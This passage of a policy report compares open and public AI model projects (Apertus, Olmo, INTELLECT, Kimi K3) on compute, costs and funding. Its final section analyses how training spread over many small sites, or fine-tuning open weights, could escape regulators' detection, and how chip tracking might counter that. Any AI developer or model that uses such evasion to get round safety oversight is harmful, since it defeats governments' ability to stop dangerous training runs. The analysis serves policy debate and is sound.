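The Swiss team did not need a commercial cloud because CSCS owns a supercomputer called Alps. But the team still relied on Nvidia. Alps contains 10,752 of the company's chips, and up to 4,096 of them worked on Apertus at once. Employees of Nvidia and of HPE, which supplied the machine, helped write *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). The engineers solved many problems themselves, but they had only a workaround for one fault in how the chips shared memory, because a full repair required a new driver.

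The main training run took about 6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the price Ai2 assumes for its own chips, this would cost about $12 million. That is cheap for a national project, though the estimate excludes salaries, failed runs and experiments.

Apertus is far behind the frontier. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it, estimated that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models at release, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The best Chinese open-weight models were four to eight months behind in 2026. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

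Version 1.5 appeared in July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the larger model trained on another 2 trillion fragments, learned to interpret images and gained an optional mode in which it reasons before answering. Artificialy found it much improved but still worse than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks, such as comparing and booking flights.

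Apertus is good enough for some sensitive work. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate government documents, including personal files from its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. Singapore's AI programme, which had built its main model on Alibaba's Qwen3, adapted Apertus for another version, partly because researchers can find out exactly what data Apertus was trained on. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions, was less satisfied and told Swissinfo that it had not yet used the model for any client.

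### OLMo

Ai2, the non-profit research institute that develops Olmo, has funding from Paul Allen, the American philanthropist and Microsoft co-founder who founded it in 2014. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights. Ai2 published the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions along with the finished models, so researchers can trace a model's reasoning back to the text it learned from.

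Training the larger Olmo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This includes little of the earlier experimentation. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work in some cases takes 82% of the effort of building a model. If that were true of Olmo 3, the whole project would have used about $15 million of computing. Ai2 argues that publishing the exploratory work saves other laboratories from repeating it. This partly answers Widder and colleagues, because it lowers the cost of entering the field as well as of using a model.

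Ettinger and colleagues tested an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, against other open models. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion weights | Apertus (first version), 70 billion | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 96.2 | 36.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 80.6 | 0.3 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
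| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |

The first Apertus had no mode for reasoning before answering, which explains much of its poor results in mathematics. Olmo nearly matched a Chinese model of the same size, but that model was a mid-sized one from 2025. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo and left Ai2 in 2026, acknowledged in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo was far from the frontier. He thought fully open methods for the later stages of training were falling further behind.

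Ai2 also depends partly on commercial companies. Nvidia provided $77 million of a $152 million award for Ai2's open models, and the US National Science Foundation provided the rest. Ai2's new computers contain Nvidia chips, and a cloud company helps run them. Ai2 would struggle to replace Nvidia's support.

In March 2026 GeekWire reported that Microsoft had hired Ai2's former chief executive and one of Olmo's leaders. The foundation that provides most of Ai2's private funding was expected to favour practical applications over new base models. A large company can hire the people who would have built the next version of Olmo, even though it cannot take back the weights already released.

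Ai2 has since published software for training much larger models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, released on 30 November 2026, presents models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. They let researchers with modest computers study how models learn, but they are too small to compete with frontier companies' models.

### How much computation these models took

Training is usually estimated to take six operations per weight for each fragment, two to produce the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weight. For the larger Apertus, this gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues made a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10^24. The extra training for version 1.5 added roughly 0.8 × 10^24.

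| Model | Weights used for each fragment | Fragments | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.06 × 10^24 |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Apertus used about a fifteenth of that number. The gap is large, but a group of European governments could afford to close it.

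More chips alone would not be enough, however. Kimi K2 was among the best open-weight models of 2025 with half as much computation as Apertus, and Olmo 3 beat Apertus with about a sixth as much. Some of the difference comes from the Swiss team's decisions to devote about 40% of the training text to languages other than English and to exclude data that other developers use. The rest probably comes from the other models' better data and more extensive training after the first stage, which depend on experienced researchers and many experiments.

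### INTELLECT and training over the internet

Prime Intellect is a San Francisco start-up backed by venture investors such as Founders Fund. In 2024 it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on servers across three continents instead of in one large data centre. It used up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Thirty contributors supplied the machines, which could join or leave during training. Prime Intellect published the weights, data and code.

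In an ordinary data centre, each group of chips works on different text, and all of them combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. INTELLECT-1 used a version of DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind had published in 2023:

1. Every site receives a complete copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for 100 steps, which takes about 40 minutes.
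3. The site calculates how much each weight has changed and rounds the change to a single byte.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second algorithm updates the shared model, using the new average and the direction of earlier updates. Every site then starts again from the result.

Rounding the adjustments and exchanging them less often cuts the total traffic between sites by a factor of 400. At four bytes per weight, the adjustments to a model with 10 billion weights take up 40 gigabytes, which take 320 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A training step took only about 24 seconds, so sites that exchanged adjustments after every step would be idle more than 90% of the time. Rounding reduces the data to 10 gigabytes, which takes 80 seconds to send, and the sites do this only once every 40 minutes.

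Real exchanges took longer because the sites had to combine their results over connections of different speeds. According to Prime Intellect's technical report, the chips were computing about 96% of the time when all the sites were in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world.

The method becomes much harder to use as models grow. Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, so one server could hold everything needed for INTELLECT-1. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, would need about 45 terabytes, or 560 H100 chips, at every site. Each exchange would take more than six hours over the same connection. Sites could divide the model between them to save memory, but they would then have to communicate during every step.

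The copies also drift apart while they train separately, and their average becomes less useful if they drift too far. A slow site can delay the others, and a dishonest operator can send back useless or sabotaged changes, which are difficult to spot among billions of numbers.

INTELLECT-1 succeeded as an experiment, but it used about a hundredth of the computation of Apertus and performed roughly like Meta's first Llama models. Prime Intellect then turned to a part of training that is easier to do over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, scattered computers generated many answers to mathematics and programming problems. Software marked the answers, and a central group of chips used the results to improve the model. Contributors only had to download the latest weights and send back text, so they did not have to wait for each other. Prime Intellect checked that contributors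 had used the right model. But INTELLECT-2 started from an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights and improved it only slightly.

Prime Intellect gave up scattered training for INTELLECT-3, released that November. It took GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and trained it further for about two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips in one cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $1.5 million. The company again published the weights and its training software. It reports that INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, ten points more than Olmo 3.1. The model is well behind the frontier of late 2026, since Z.ai has released several stronger generations and even those trail the leading American systems.

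INTELLECT-3 is probably the most capable model from the three projects. It reached that level by relying on a Chinese company's weights and a single data centre for training.

### The cost of running Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is stronger than Apertus or Olmo and free to download, but running it takes a lot of hardware. At half a byte per weight, its 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights takes at least 18 chips. In practice, the owner would want three servers with eight chips each, to leave some memory for running the model.

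At $2 per chip-hour, 24 chips cost about $420,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses them. A hospital that sends 1,000 requests a day would pay about $1.15 per request, while a cloud company that handles 100,000 a day on the same chips would pay just over a cent. The hospital will therefore be tempted to use the cloud company's copy and give up much of its independence. Newer chips have more memory, so the hospital would need fewer of them, but each one costs more.

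The larger Apertus would fit on a single H100 under the same assumption, at a cost of about $17,500 a year, which many public bodies could afford. Most people who try Apertus will still want someone else to host it. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports that the organisation set aside over 115,000 chip-hours on 20 clusters to serve the first version.

Ordinary organisations can run Apertus, but it is too weak to counter a frontier company. Few can afford to run K3 on their own, though they could share the cost through a cooperative. Ten hospitals with the same privacy rules, for example, might run one copy without depending on its developer, Moonshot, for $42,000 a year each plus the salaries of maintenance staff. They would still depend on each other and on whoever rents them the chips.

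### Public money and state owners

Chatham House argues that decentralising AI should be a policy goal in its own right, and that public research institutes and supercomputing centres are among the few bodies able to compete with the big companies. But a public developer still belongs to a state, which makes it a questionable safeguard against military control.

An owner's control over a model depends on what it publishes. Switzerland cannot take Apertus back from Ticino, Singapore or anyone else, and a group with a few thousand chips could use the published recipe to train a successor. But Switzerland can decide whether there will be another official version and what it learns. The Swiss team trained Apertus to follow a charter of Swiss constitutional values on controversial subjects. Outsiders have no vote on the charter, but they can read it and train the model to follow a different one,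 which they cannot do with a closed model.

Public owners also have other uses for their computers. Apertus uses a significant share of the Swiss programme's public computing, and its community lead told Swissinfo that people disagree about this. Some disagreement is healthy, because voters and scientists can at least argue about how a public supercomputer is used, while Meta's users could not do so when Mark Zuckerberg decided to close Muse Spark.

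Not every state gives its citizens that opportunity, and governments seldom fund models purely out of generosity. A United Arab Emirates research council released an open model, Falcon, in 2023. American officials justify funding Ai2 partly as a way to preserve US leadership in AI.

Publishing Apertus creates a community of researchers outside the government who know how to build such a system. A government could still use the same engineers and supercomputer to train a secret model, but these researchers could explain to the public what it might do. Several countries with independent universities would be a better safeguard than one, because their governments would be less likely to cut funding or impose secrecy at the same time.

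### Training that no one can locate

Training across many sites could also help developers evade safety rules. Governments can find a large data centre by its electricity use, construction or chip purchases. At the speed Apertus achieved, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 41,000 chips working for 90 days and drawing about 23 megawatts, which is hard to hide in one place. If the chips were divided among 100 sites, each site would draw less than a quarter of a megawatt and look like an ordinary small data centre.

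Prime Intellect announced its INTELLECT-1 training run, and a regulator could have ordered the company to stop it. A group training a model in secret would have to hide 100 sites, give each one enough chips to hold the model, and detect saboteurs without knowing who its own members were. This seems very hard for a frontier model today, though better methods could make it easier.

Downloading a strong open-weight model and fine-tuning it is a simpler way to avoid safety rules. INTELLECT-3 used 512 chips, and rules that apply only to enormous training runs would not cover a project of that size, even in a single building.

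Governments could instead require chip makers to record who buys their products, and cloud companies to report customers who rent a great many chips. Such rules would be enforceable mainly because few companies make the chips and own the data centres, the concentration that Widder and colleagues criticised. If open developers no longer depended on those companies, governments would lose one of their best ways to stop a training run that might produce an AI nobody could control. But the same dependence lets a government that can trace the chips stop a university from building a model simply because the government does not control it.
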